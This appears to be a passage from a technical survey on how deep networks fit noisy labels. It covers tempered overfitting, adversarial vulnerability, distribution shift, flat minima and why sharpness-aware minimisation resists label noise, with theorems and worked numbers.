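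Early-stopped networks, by contrast, approached zero test error on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 as the data grew, despite sizeable label noise. In a synthetic regression task, test error came close to the best possible value, then rose once training error dropped below the noise level. So the harm seems to come more from fitting the wrong labels than from their presence in the data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports this by penalising memorisation in an image model trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise. A strong enough penalty lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled images but left it high on the others, and test accuracy peaked at a penalty of this strength.

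There is also some theory, mainly for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Training an infinitely wide network can be equivalent to kernel regression. Mallinar and colleagues show that if the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$, the test error of the solution that fits the noisy targets exactly tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, compared with a best possible value of $\sigma^2$. For the common Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha = (d+1)/d$, which gives $1.5\sigma^2$ for $d = 2$ and $1.01\sigma^2$ for $d = 100$. The derivation starts from an approximation from statistical physics, but their simulations match the result well.

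The dependence on dimension helps explain why some networks don't overfit benignly even though benign overfitting has been proved in some settings. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the results for neural networks require data with a dimension well above the number of examples. According to *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025), earlier proofs for linear classification also covered only rather specialised models of the data.

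In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) prove a result that does not require a very high or very low input dimension. They study deep networks whose weights are 0 or 1 and show that overfitting is tempered both for the smallest interpolating network and for one drawn at random. If labels are flipped independently of the input at rate $\varepsilon$, the error on noisy labels concentrates around $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that is again 32%, or 20% on clean labels. For noise that depends on the input, they prove only an upper bound, which is about 39% on noisy labels at the same rate. The proof assumes that a fixed "teacher" network generates the true labels, that the training set is much larger than the square of the input dimension, and that inputs almost never repeat. The result does not cover networks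 trained by gradient descent.

### Why 20% wrong labels give about 20% errors

The simplest interpolating classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the training set is dense, that example almost always has the same true class as the input. But its recorded label is wrong with probability 0.2, and the rule copies it. Each wrong label damages predictions in the small region where its example is the closest, and together these regions cover about a fifth of the data.

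A majority vote among several neighbours corrects most of these errors. With three neighbours, the majority is wrong only if at least two of their labels are wrong, which has probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$. With five, the probability is 0.058. But the classifier no longer fits every training label, because neighbours can outvote a mislabelled example.

Deep networks behave more like a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour than like one that takes a vote among several. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, with no separate label for cats. They mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which corrupted only 3% of the training set. After training to zero training error, the network called roughly 30% of the test cats objects and classified the other animals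 about as well as it did without the mislabelling.

They call this distributional generalisation, meaning that a classifier's outputs on new inputs follow the same distribution as its outputs on the training set. For interpolating classifiers, their main conjecture makes it precise. Let $L(x)$ be any way of sorting inputs into groups that the same kind of network could learn accurately if given the groups as labels. Then the pairs

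$$(L(x), f(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad (L(x), y)$$

have nearly the same distribution on new data, where $f(x)$ is the network's prediction and $y$ is the noisy label. The condition on $L$ matters. A fully connected network, which can't tell cats from dogs reliably, doesn't confine its errors to cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal also scrambled the labels of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a random pattern of confusions, and the network's test errors followed the same pattern. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%, although it often gave the label to the wrong dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture only for the nearest-neighbour rule, and only if the nearest training example to a random test input is itself distributed almost like a random input. For networks, the conjecture rests on experiments and has known exceptions. Early-stopped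 networks don't reproduce the noise, and neither do ensembles, because averaging many independently trained networks acts like the vote described above.

Fitting wrong labels does not by itself make a model inaccurate on new data. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five methods that all fit nearly every label of 4,096 training examples, on a task where 15% of labels are wrong on average. Every interpolating method must store the same amount of information about the noise, about 0.6 bits per example on this task, but the share that affects predictions on new inputs varies widely. The error above the best possible was 0.131 for a single decision tree, 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.005 for a random forest. A purpose-built method reached 0.001 by looking up the stored label for training inputs and taking a smoothed vote everywhere else. These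 results do not show whether SGD finds such accurate models, or whether they sit in flat regions of the loss landscape.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks given ordinary training on arithmetic tasks memorised noisy examples but still generalised later, as in grokking. They fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order in image classification.

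### Small changes to the input

A classifier can have perfect clean test accuracy and still be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. For example, the lookup method can produce a classifier that is correct everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training examples. Its test error is zero because a new input almost never coincides with a training example. But an attacker who can shift an input slightly can move it onto a nearby mislabelled example and change the prediction.

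Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this into a theorem about every classifier that fits the noisy labels. Suppose that a set of $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ contains a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball holds at least a share $c_2/k$, and that all points in a ball have the same true class. If random flips occur at rate $\eta$ and the number of training examples is at least

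$$m = \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability $1-\delta$, an attacker who can move inputs by $2\rho$ causes an error on at least a share $c_1$ of the data. The reasoning is that with this many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart. With 100 equal balls covering all the data, 20% noise and $\delta = 0.05$, about 3,800 examples are enough. With 1% noise it takes about 76,000.

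One experiment used a toy dataset of 4,000 training examples, made by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, with some labels flipped. At the highest level of pixel noise, a fully trained network had almost no ordinary test error over a range of flip rates, but a much higher error under adversarial attack. Most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled examples of the other class in the network's internal representation.

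They also found that adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to fool the model, fits fewer wrong labels. On MNIST with 15% of labels randomised, the adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of them from the randomised set. That set held about 9,000 examples, so the network still fitted most of the noise.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the strong assumption that the data fall into single-class balls. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover a bounded region that contains all the data. For two classes and random flips at rate $\eta$, they prove that with at least $\frac{8N}{\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$ examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any model and training method. Every interpolating classifier is wrong on at least a quarter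 of inputs when an attacker can move them by up to $\rho$.

The theorem is limited because $N$ grows exponentially with dimension. The paper estimates that the theorem would need about $10^{784}$ examples to explain an effect that experiments already show with 50,000 MNIST images. The paper also constructs data on a high-dimensional sphere for which a robust interpolating classifier exists even with exponentially many examples, so the bound can't be tightened in general. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend partly on how they classify the space between training points, which the theorem doesn't cover.

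The type of label noise also affects adversarial robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong. Random errors at the same rates reduced robustness more, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The human mistakes were mostly on unusual images, which have few similar images whose predictions a wrong label could affect. Most experiments on label noise use random flips, so they may overstate the harm from real annotation errors.

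Later work extends the concern to regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that a model which benignly overfits noise can have an enormous error under adversarial attack even if the true function is robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on adversarial error that cover all interpolating estimators.

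### New environments

Shortcuts, such as traces in X-ray images that identify the hospital, are a more common worry than attackers. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that interpolation can make it impossible to avoid such shortcuts, even when no labels are wrong.

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an input is $y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The core signal $\mu_c$ is the same everywhere. The strength of the shortcut $\mu_s$ depends on $\theta$, which varies between environments from $-1$ to $1$. A linear classifier $w$ then has error

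$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w$ leans on the shortcut at least as much as on the core signal, its error is 50% or more at $\theta = -1$.

Suppose 800 training examples have $\theta = 1$ and 100 have $\theta = 0$, and the shortcut vector is twice as long as the core vector. A classifier that averages all the examples, each multiplied by its label, learns 1 unit of core signal and about $\frac{800}{900} \times 4 = 3.6$ units of shortcut, so it fails badly at $\theta = -1$. Giving the 800 examples less weight would reduce the shortcut, but in very high dimensions a classifier can fit an example with a margin only by giving that example some weight of its own, and each of the 800 adds some of the shortcut.

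The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each of two environments, one with $\theta = 1$ and the other with $\theta$ not too far below zero. For some signal strengths, noise level and dimension above the number of examples, three results then hold, each with at least 99% probability. First, a two-stage method that doesn't interpolate reaches any chosen low error in the worst environment. Second, some classifier fits all the data with a positive margin. Third, every method that fits the data with at least a given margin, which can be very small, has a worst-environment error of at least 50%. The theorem doesn't show that such settings are typical.

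Their remedy is to train one classifier per environment on half the data, then use the other half to combine the two classifiers, under the constraint that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. In the example above, this constraint gives the classifier from the 800 examples a weight of about zero.

In simulations, five popular methods for learning invariant features beat ordinary training in low dimensions but lost their advantage once they interpolated, meaning they fit every training label. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a penalty meant to equalise error rates between backgrounds stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate. With the two-stage method, the same penalty cut the gap in error rates by 20% on average at every model size.

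### When better test accuracy means worse accuracy under shift

Wald and colleagues' model has no label noise. A later paper, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), studies label noise and distribution shift together. Studies commonly find that models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. The paper reports that fitting label noise can reverse this relationship.

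In one experiment, more than 400 image networks were fine-tuned on a version of a satellite photograph dataset that ties the correct label to the region. Each label was corrupted with probability 0.5, and the networks were tested on data without the artificial tie. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. Networks trained on clean labels showed the usual positive relation. So did networks that hadn't fitted all the noisy labels because of early stopping, regularisation or small size, though more weakly. The shortcut from region to label didn't reverse the relation without label noise. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, but on coloured handwritten digits the relation also went from positive to negative as the noise increased.

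The explanation is that the features which truly determine the class can't explain a wrong label. To fit it, the model has to use irrelevant features, and a shift can then change those. Their theorem covers a linear classifier on data where one set of features determines the label and the shift affects only the others. Three conditions apply to the trained classifier: the $s$ irrelevant features it uses all have weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, the average shift pushes against those weights with strength $\gamma$, and no score in the positive class exceeds a limit $C \le \tau\gamma s$. If the shift also varies independently across features with spread $\sigma$, a correctly classified positive input becomes wrong with probability at least

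$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s\,(\tau\gamma - C/s)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, this is 12% for 25 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. The reversal depends largely on the second condition, since it disappeared in the simulations as the shift became perpendicular to the weights.

In those simulations, larger training sets with noisy labels raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under distribution shift, because they contained more wrong labels in total and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them.

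Memorisation can also help under shift. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a linear model, that fitting examples with rare features can help on new combinations of those features. If the targets are noisy, the proof needs a stronger assumption about how quickly feature frequencies fall off, and the noise adds an error that shrinks as more examples contain the feature. Rare examples can be hard to tell apart from mislabelled ones using the training data alone, as with an unusual cat and a dog labelled "cat". In 2020 experiments by Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, adversarial training failed to fit rare but correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones, and the strongest version cut accuracy on clean test images from 95.3% to 81.6%.

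## Can a flat solution fit wrong labels?

Networks that fit wrong labels usually lose accuracy, so flatness would protect accuracy if flat solutions could not fit those labels. Flat solutions provably cannot fit wrong labels in small networks with a single input trained on squared error. The protection weakens as the number of inputs grows, and it fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

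### The learning rate limits the curvature

Take a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. The gradient is $h(\theta-\theta^*)$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed number:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^* = (1-\eta h)\,(\theta_t-\theta^*)$$

The distance stays bounded only if $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which means $h \le 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is 20. At $h = 10$ a single step lands exactly on the minimum. At $h = 20$ the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, staying the same distance from it. At $h = 25$ the distance grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it is about 58 times as large.

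With many weights, the gradient near a minimum $w^*$ is approximately $H(w-w^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Gradient descent then moves independently along each eigenvector of $H$. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, becomes unstable first, so gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where $\lambda_{\max} \le 2/\eta$.

This condition limits where training can stay but doesn't predict which of the permitted solutions training will reach. It also relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss near the minimum. Still, real training often runs into this limit, with $\lambda_{\max}$ climbing to about $2/\eta$ and then hovering there, a regime known as the edge of stability.

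### Why a flat solution cannot be very jagged

Suppose a network has one input and three training points, at $x = 0$, $0.1$ and $0.2$, with labels 0, 1 and 0. The middle label is wrong. To fit all three, the network's output has to rise with a slope of 10 and then fall with a slope of −10, so its slope changes by 20 around the middle point.

In a rectifier network with one hidden layer, each neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{relu}(ux-b)$ adds one bend, where the slope changes by $|uv|$. The two-weight network from the rescaling example had $\lambda_{\max} = u^2+v^2$ at its minima, and $u^2+v^2$ is never less than $2|uv|$. A strong bend therefore needs high loss curvature, however the weights are scaled. Rescaling can also give a smooth function high loss curvature, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is a poor way to rank networks, but a low value still rules out strong bends here.

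Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turn this into a bound. Let the inputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, with $R \ge 1$, and let $L$ be half the average squared error on the training set. Wherever the loss is twice differentiable,

$$\int_{-R}^{R} |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2} - \frac12 + R\sqrt{2L}$$

The left side sums the changes in slope, each multiplied by a weight $g(x)$ that is largest in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the edges. The proof splits the Hessian into two parts. The first depends on how the output changes with the model's weights, and its top eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the integral. The second is proportional to the remaining errors and can lower $\lambda_{\max}$ by at most $2R\sqrt{2L}$.

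For a network that fits every label, $L$ is zero. If gradient descent has settled, $\lambda_{\max}/2$ is at most $1/\eta$, so the weighted total of slope changes can't exceed $1/\eta - \tfrac12$, or 9.5 at $\eta = 0.1$. With 21 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and labels that alternate between 0 and 1, the slope has to change by 20 at each of the 19 interior points. The weight is 0.14 at the centre and below 0.001 at the last interior point on either side. For a function that joins the points with almost straight lines, the weighted total is about 15.5, so gradient descent can settle on it only if the learning rate is about 0.06 or less. With 41 points, there are twice as many bends and each is twice as strong, so the total roughly quadruples and the learning rate has to be below 0.02.

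Qiao and colleagues prove the same scaling for random errors. They take evenly spaced inputs, a true function that is zero everywhere, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the labels. With high probability, every function that fits all $n$ labels has a weighted total of order $\sigma n^2$. Gradient descent can't settle on any of them unless the learning rate is of order $1/n^2$, no matter how many neurons the network has. (Label noise here means errors in a numerical target, not a wrong class.)

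### What the single-input theorem guarantees

Refusing to fit noise is easy, since a constant function does it. The main theorem shows that flat solutions can also learn the true function well. On an interval $I$ in the interior of the data that contains $n_I$ training points, the mean squared error against the true function is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n_I}\right)^{4/5}\left(\frac{R}{\eta}+\sigma R^2\right)^{2/5}$$

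up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data cuts this by a factor of 6.3. No method can do better than the $4/5$ power in the worst case over functions of this kind, and kernel regression can't beat $2/3$, for which the factor is 4.6.

The assumptions matter as much as the rate:

- The network has one hidden layer of rectifiers and one input, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $2/\eta$.
- Its weights are bounded, and its error on the noisy training labels is no larger than the true function's, both overall and on the interval.
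- The true function is itself bounded, and its total change of slope is at most of order $1/\eta + \sigma R$.
- The interval excludes the edges, where $g$ is too small to restrain anything. For evenly distributed inputs it can cover the middle two thirds.

Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution with such a low training error, though it did so in their experiments over a wide range of learning rates. The condition on the true function matters in practice because the limit on jaggedness applies to signal as well as noise, so a solution can be too flat. They trained a network of 100 neurons on 30 noisy samples of a tent-shaped function. The fit was simple at a learning rate of 0.4, but at 0.01 the network fit the noise. As the learning rate increased, the error fell and then rose, because very large steps produced a function too simple to fit the tent.

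### With many inputs, a neuron can hide a wrong label

The weakness at the edges becomes serious when the input has many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius, so almost every data point is close to the surface. In some direction, each of these points lies farther out than nearly all the others, and a neuron aimed in that direction can activate for that point and almost no others.

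A neuron that fires on very few training examples barely affects the curvature, because the Hessian is an average over the training set. If it fires on one example in 512, its contribution is divided by 512. The network can give it large weights, use it to fit one wrong label and remain flat. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) call this neural shattering in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, they show that flatness constrains a bend at distance $t$ from the centre with a strength proportional to $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$. Halfway out, this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten.

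Flat solutions still provably generalise, in the sense that the gap between training error and expected error goes to zero as the training set grows. With $n$ training examples and $d$ inputs, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and for some data distributions the largest gap among flat solutions shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. With ten inputs, halving the gap at this second rate takes about 45 times as much data. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, have a gap that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ whatever the number of inputs, and halving it at that rate takes 16 times as much data. With more than seven inputs, the largest gap among flat solutions provably shrinks more slowly than this for those distributions.

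Training may not find the worst case, so experiments are also needed. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a simple linear function of ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, $\lambda_{\max}$ hovered around 2.2, as the stability condition predicts. Each neuron fired on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, which is roughly the error of a network that copies the noisy labels, since the noise had variance 1. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

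The second run changed two things, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. A separate experiment varied the input dimension from one to five. In five dimensions without weight decay, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.1}$, so going from 32 to 512 examples removed about a quarter of it. With weight decay, the error fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$, so the same increase removed at least three quarters.

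The theory covers two-layer networks with inputs spread evenly over a ball. Photographs are not spread this way, and their structure might leave fewer directions in which a single example stands out from the rest. Flat image classifiers might therefore have more trouble fitting wrong labels, but these theorems don't establish that.

### Cross-entropy lets a classifier become flat by becoming certain

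The analysis so far used squared error. With cross-entropy, a network can also become flat by raising its confidence. For two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the training label. This is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Suppose a network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, with a positive margin. Scaling up its output makes $p(1-p)$ shrink exponentially, while the sensitivity of the output to the weights grows much more slowly. The curvature therefore goes to zero, although the network still makes the same wrong predictions.

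Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that even with one input variable, arbitrarily flat solutions exist that overfit and are wrongly certain everywhere. The weights of these solutions grow without limit as the curvature approaches zero. Flat solutions still have close to the best possible generalization guarantees between the leftmost and rightmost inputs where they are uncertain.

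For classifiers, then, $\lambda_{\max} \le 2/\eta$ does not rule out fitting wrong labels. It may still slow the fitting, since a network must first pass through less confident states where the loss is more sharply curved.

### Only the flattest interpolators are shown to generalise

Another approach is to let the network fit every label and ask which of the many interpolating solutions is best. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study multi-index data, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. The simplest case is a label that depends on one weighted sum of, say, 100 inputs. They use two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs, squared error and as many examples as input dimensions, and they measure sharpness by the Hessian trace.

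Rescaling can make any solution sharper, so their first step is to find how flat rescaling can make it. Let a rectifier neuron have input weights of length 1 and output weight $a$. Multiplying the input weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the output weight by $\alpha$ changes the neuron's contribution to the trace to

$$\alpha^2 B_1 + \frac{a^2B_2}{\alpha^2}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ depend on the data and the neuron's direction. The smallest possible value is $2|a|\sqrt{B_1B_2}$. For Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions this is of order $|a|\sqrt d$, so the flattest version of the whole network has a trace of order $\sqrt d\,\sum_j |a_j|$. Once rescaling is out of the way, flatness comes down to the total size of the output weights.

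For rectifiers, interpolators whose neurons point almost at right angles to the directions that matter predict badly, and even after the best rescaling their sharpness is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the minimum possible. Any interpolator whose sharpness is within a constant factor of that minimum generalises, with an error that falls as a power of $n$. Such a network spreads its computation evenly across neurons, with none of its $m$ output weights larger than order $1/m$, rather than reserving a neuron for one mislabelled example.

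The second result holds only when the labels are very clean. The standard deviation of the noise must be at most of order $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$. With 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the sizes in their experiments, that is about 0.0006 or less, for a signal of size around 1. Vardhan and colleagues explain that at higher noise, a large part of each label is unrelated to anything the neurons compute, and every interpolator becomes about as sharp as a bad one, so flatness no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

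Moderate flatness does not guarantee that a network generalises, because bad interpolators can be moderately flat too. No training method is known to reach the flattest solutions in general. In their experiments, Vardhan and colleagues fixed the neurons' directions and found the output weights with a convex solver rather than gradient descent. The flattest solutions generalised for targets built from five directions. For one-direction targets with rectifiers, however, flatness and error were poorly related, because networks whose neurons were poorly aligned with the target could also interpolate with small output weights. Earlier counterexamples, in which even the flattest interpolators fail, use inputs whose coordinates take only two values.

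### Sharpness rises with wrong labels, and with harder problems

Image classifiers do fit wrong labels under ordinary training, but the solutions they reach may be sharper. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 after randomly corrupting 0, 10, 20 or 40% of the labels. As the noise increased, the solutions became sharper and sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap. This agrees with Fan and colleagues, who found that wrongly labelled examples shrink the low-loss basin more than correctly labelled ones. However, Neyshabur and colleagues found that in smaller networks, random labels sometimes gave less sharp solutions than true ones.

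The measure is a version of relative flatness for the last layer. As defined, it keeps only the terms that pair a class's weights with themselves, which brings back the problem Opazo described. In the earlier example, shifting the class weights from 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 11 and 10 raises the measure from 1.08 to about 63.

Its usefulness also varies widely between settings. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.76 across 84 residual networks, 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.12 for VGG-16, an older convolutional design. Data augmentation had the opposite pattern to label noise. Networks trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, were about twice as sharp as networks trained without augmentation (5.0 against 2.5) and about seven points more accurate.

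Mason-Williams and colleagues separate two causes of sharpness in a much simpler task, in which a small network classifies 100 points by which of two concentric circles they lie on. They randomised the labels with a probability between 0 and 0.9 and trained 100 networks at each probability. Solutions for randomised labels were much sharper by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, and test accuracy generally fell.

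They then kept every label correct and moved the inner circle outwards. The outer circle has a radius of 1, so the output has to switch classes over a distance of 0.5 when the inner radius is 0.5, and over a distance of 0.1 when it is 0.9. The argument about slopes predicts a sharper solution in the second case, and they found one. These networks all classified every training and test point correctly.

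Randomised labels gave far larger values than close circles, by orders of magnitude for relative flatness. Part of the difference could come from longer training, because the networks with randomised labels trained for 20,000 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for 300.

Sharpness responds to how abruptly a network's output has to change near its training data. A wrong label forces an abrupt change, and so does a correct label on an example close to another class. If someone trains the same network in the same way on two versions of a dataset, a sharper result on one is a reason to check its labels, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong or the classes are simply close together. Clean test data would show which, but would also make the sharpness measurement mostly unnecessary. Comparing sharpness between architectures or training recipes supports even weaker conclusions, as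 the Mixup result shows. Low sharpness doesn't guarantee that a network has avoided fitting wrong labels, because rarely firing neurons and extreme confidence can both hide a fitted error.

### Fresh label noise at every step

All the label noise above is fixed, so a wrong label stays wrong throughout training and the network can learn it. Some training methods instead add new random noise to the labels at every step, which pushes training towards flat solutions.

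The two-weight network, which fits its single target of 1 wherever $uv = 1$, shows how. At each step, add a new random error $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the target. With $r = uv - 1 - \varepsilon$, gradient descent changes $u$ by $-\eta r v$ and $v$ by $-\eta r u$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$u^2 - v^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

Without the noise, $r$ goes to zero as the network fits its target, and the imbalance between the weights stops changing. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 is stable at curvatures up to 200, so it would stay at $(10, 0.1)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 100. Fresh noise keeps the average of $r^2$ at $\sigma^2$ or more, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it halves on average within about 28,000 steps, and the weights end up near $(1, 1)$, the flattest solution.

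Damian, Ma and Lee proved a general version in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). SGD with fresh label noise ends up near a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty is stronger for larger learning rates, noisier labels and smaller batches.

The added noise is centered on whatever label the dataset contains. If someone had mistakenly recorded the target as 3, the same drift would take both weights to about $\sqrt3$, the flattest solution that fits the wrong label.

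## Why does sharpness-aware minimisation resist label noise?

Most of the evidence suggests that SAM resists label noise because it slows the fitting of wrong labels relative to correct ones during training. How it does this is less settled. Reaching a flat solution isn't enough to explain the resistance, since flat solutions can also fit wrong labels. In some experiments SAM improves accuracy by tens of percentage points, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline.

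### The original results

Foret and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each noise rate. They ran SGD, Mixup and SAM themselves and took scores for methods designed for noisy labels from earlier papers. One of these methods, MentorNet, uses a second network to weight each training example, and MentorMix combines that idea with Mixup. Foret and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which trains a network, replaces the labels with its predictions and trains a new network on the new labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

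| Noise rate | SGD | Mixup | MentorNet | MentorMix | SAM | Bootstrapping with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 83.8 | 74.2 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

SAM has no component for handling noisy labels, yet it beat every earlier method in the comparison except MentorMix. When combined with bootstrapping, it roughly matched MentorMix.

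The error rates in the SGD column, about 15%, 31%, 52% and 74%, are not far below the noise rates, which is typical of networks that have fitted their wrong labels. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, trained a network of the same depth for the same number of epochs but scored each run at its best epoch. SGD reached accuracies of 92.1%, 88.9%, 83.2% and 63.2% at the four noise rates, and SAM reached 93.9%, 90.9%, 87.4% and 70.7%. SAM's lead was about 2 to 7 points, down from 10 to 52. Most of the original gap therefore probably arose because the SGD network had memorised its wrong labels and the SAM network hadn't, and early stopping closes much of it.

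### The advantage appears before convergence

Baek and colleagues study the advantage SAM still has over SGD at the best epoch. They use 1-SAM, which perturbs the weights separately for each example, because it gives the largest gains. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, its best test accuracy was 17 points above SGD's.

That best epoch comes before the network has fitted many of its wrong labels, when the loss is still far from converged. The flatness of the final solution can't explain a difference in accuracy that appears before training reaches it.

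Two of their results in linear models strengthen the point. SAM still raised the best accuracy when there were more training examples than weights. With enough examples and noisy labels, such a model has only one minimum, so SAM can't be helping by choosing a flatter one. They also ran ordinary SAM, which uses one perturbation for the whole training set. With a very large perturbation, it reached a point with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy, so flatness measured this way did not track accuracy.

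Flatness may still play a role during training, since SAM penalises steep surroundings at every step. Zhang and colleagues' own method, gradient norm aware minimisation, penalises the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the weights, which controls $\lambda_{\max}$ at a minimum of the loss. Added to SGD, it beat SAM at all four noise rates, scoring 73.8% against SAM's 70.7% at 80% noise. So a second way of training for flatness also helps with wrong labels, although these scores don't separate the effect of flatness from other effects of the penalty.

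### Two parts of each example's gradient

Baek and colleagues look for the cause in the gradient of a single example. Take two classes, with labels $t = 1$ and $t = -1$, and a network with one output $f$ whose sign gives the predicted class. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights for one example is

$$-\nabla_w \ell = t\;\underbrace{\sigma(-t f)}_{\text{logit term}}\;\underbrace{\nabla_w f}_{\text{Jacobian term}}$$

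The logit term is the probability that the model gives to the class opposite the label. It is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it fits well, so it scales the example's effect on the weights. The Jacobian term measures how the output responds to each weight, so it sets the direction of that effect.

1-SAM computes both terms at the perturbed weights, so either could explain its resistance to label noise, although in a linear model only the logit term can.

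### The linear case

In a linear model, $f = w \cdot x$ and the Jacobian term is simply $x$, whatever the weights are. Let $z = t\,(w \cdot x)$ be the margin measured against the training label, so that $z$ is positive when the model agrees with the label. The loss rises fastest when the weights move along $-t x$. A step of length $\rho$ in that direction lowers the margin by $C = \rho\|x\|$, and the example's gradient changes by a factor of

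$$\frac{\sigma(-z + C)}{\sigma(-z)} = \frac{1 + e^{z}}{1 + e^{z - C}}$$

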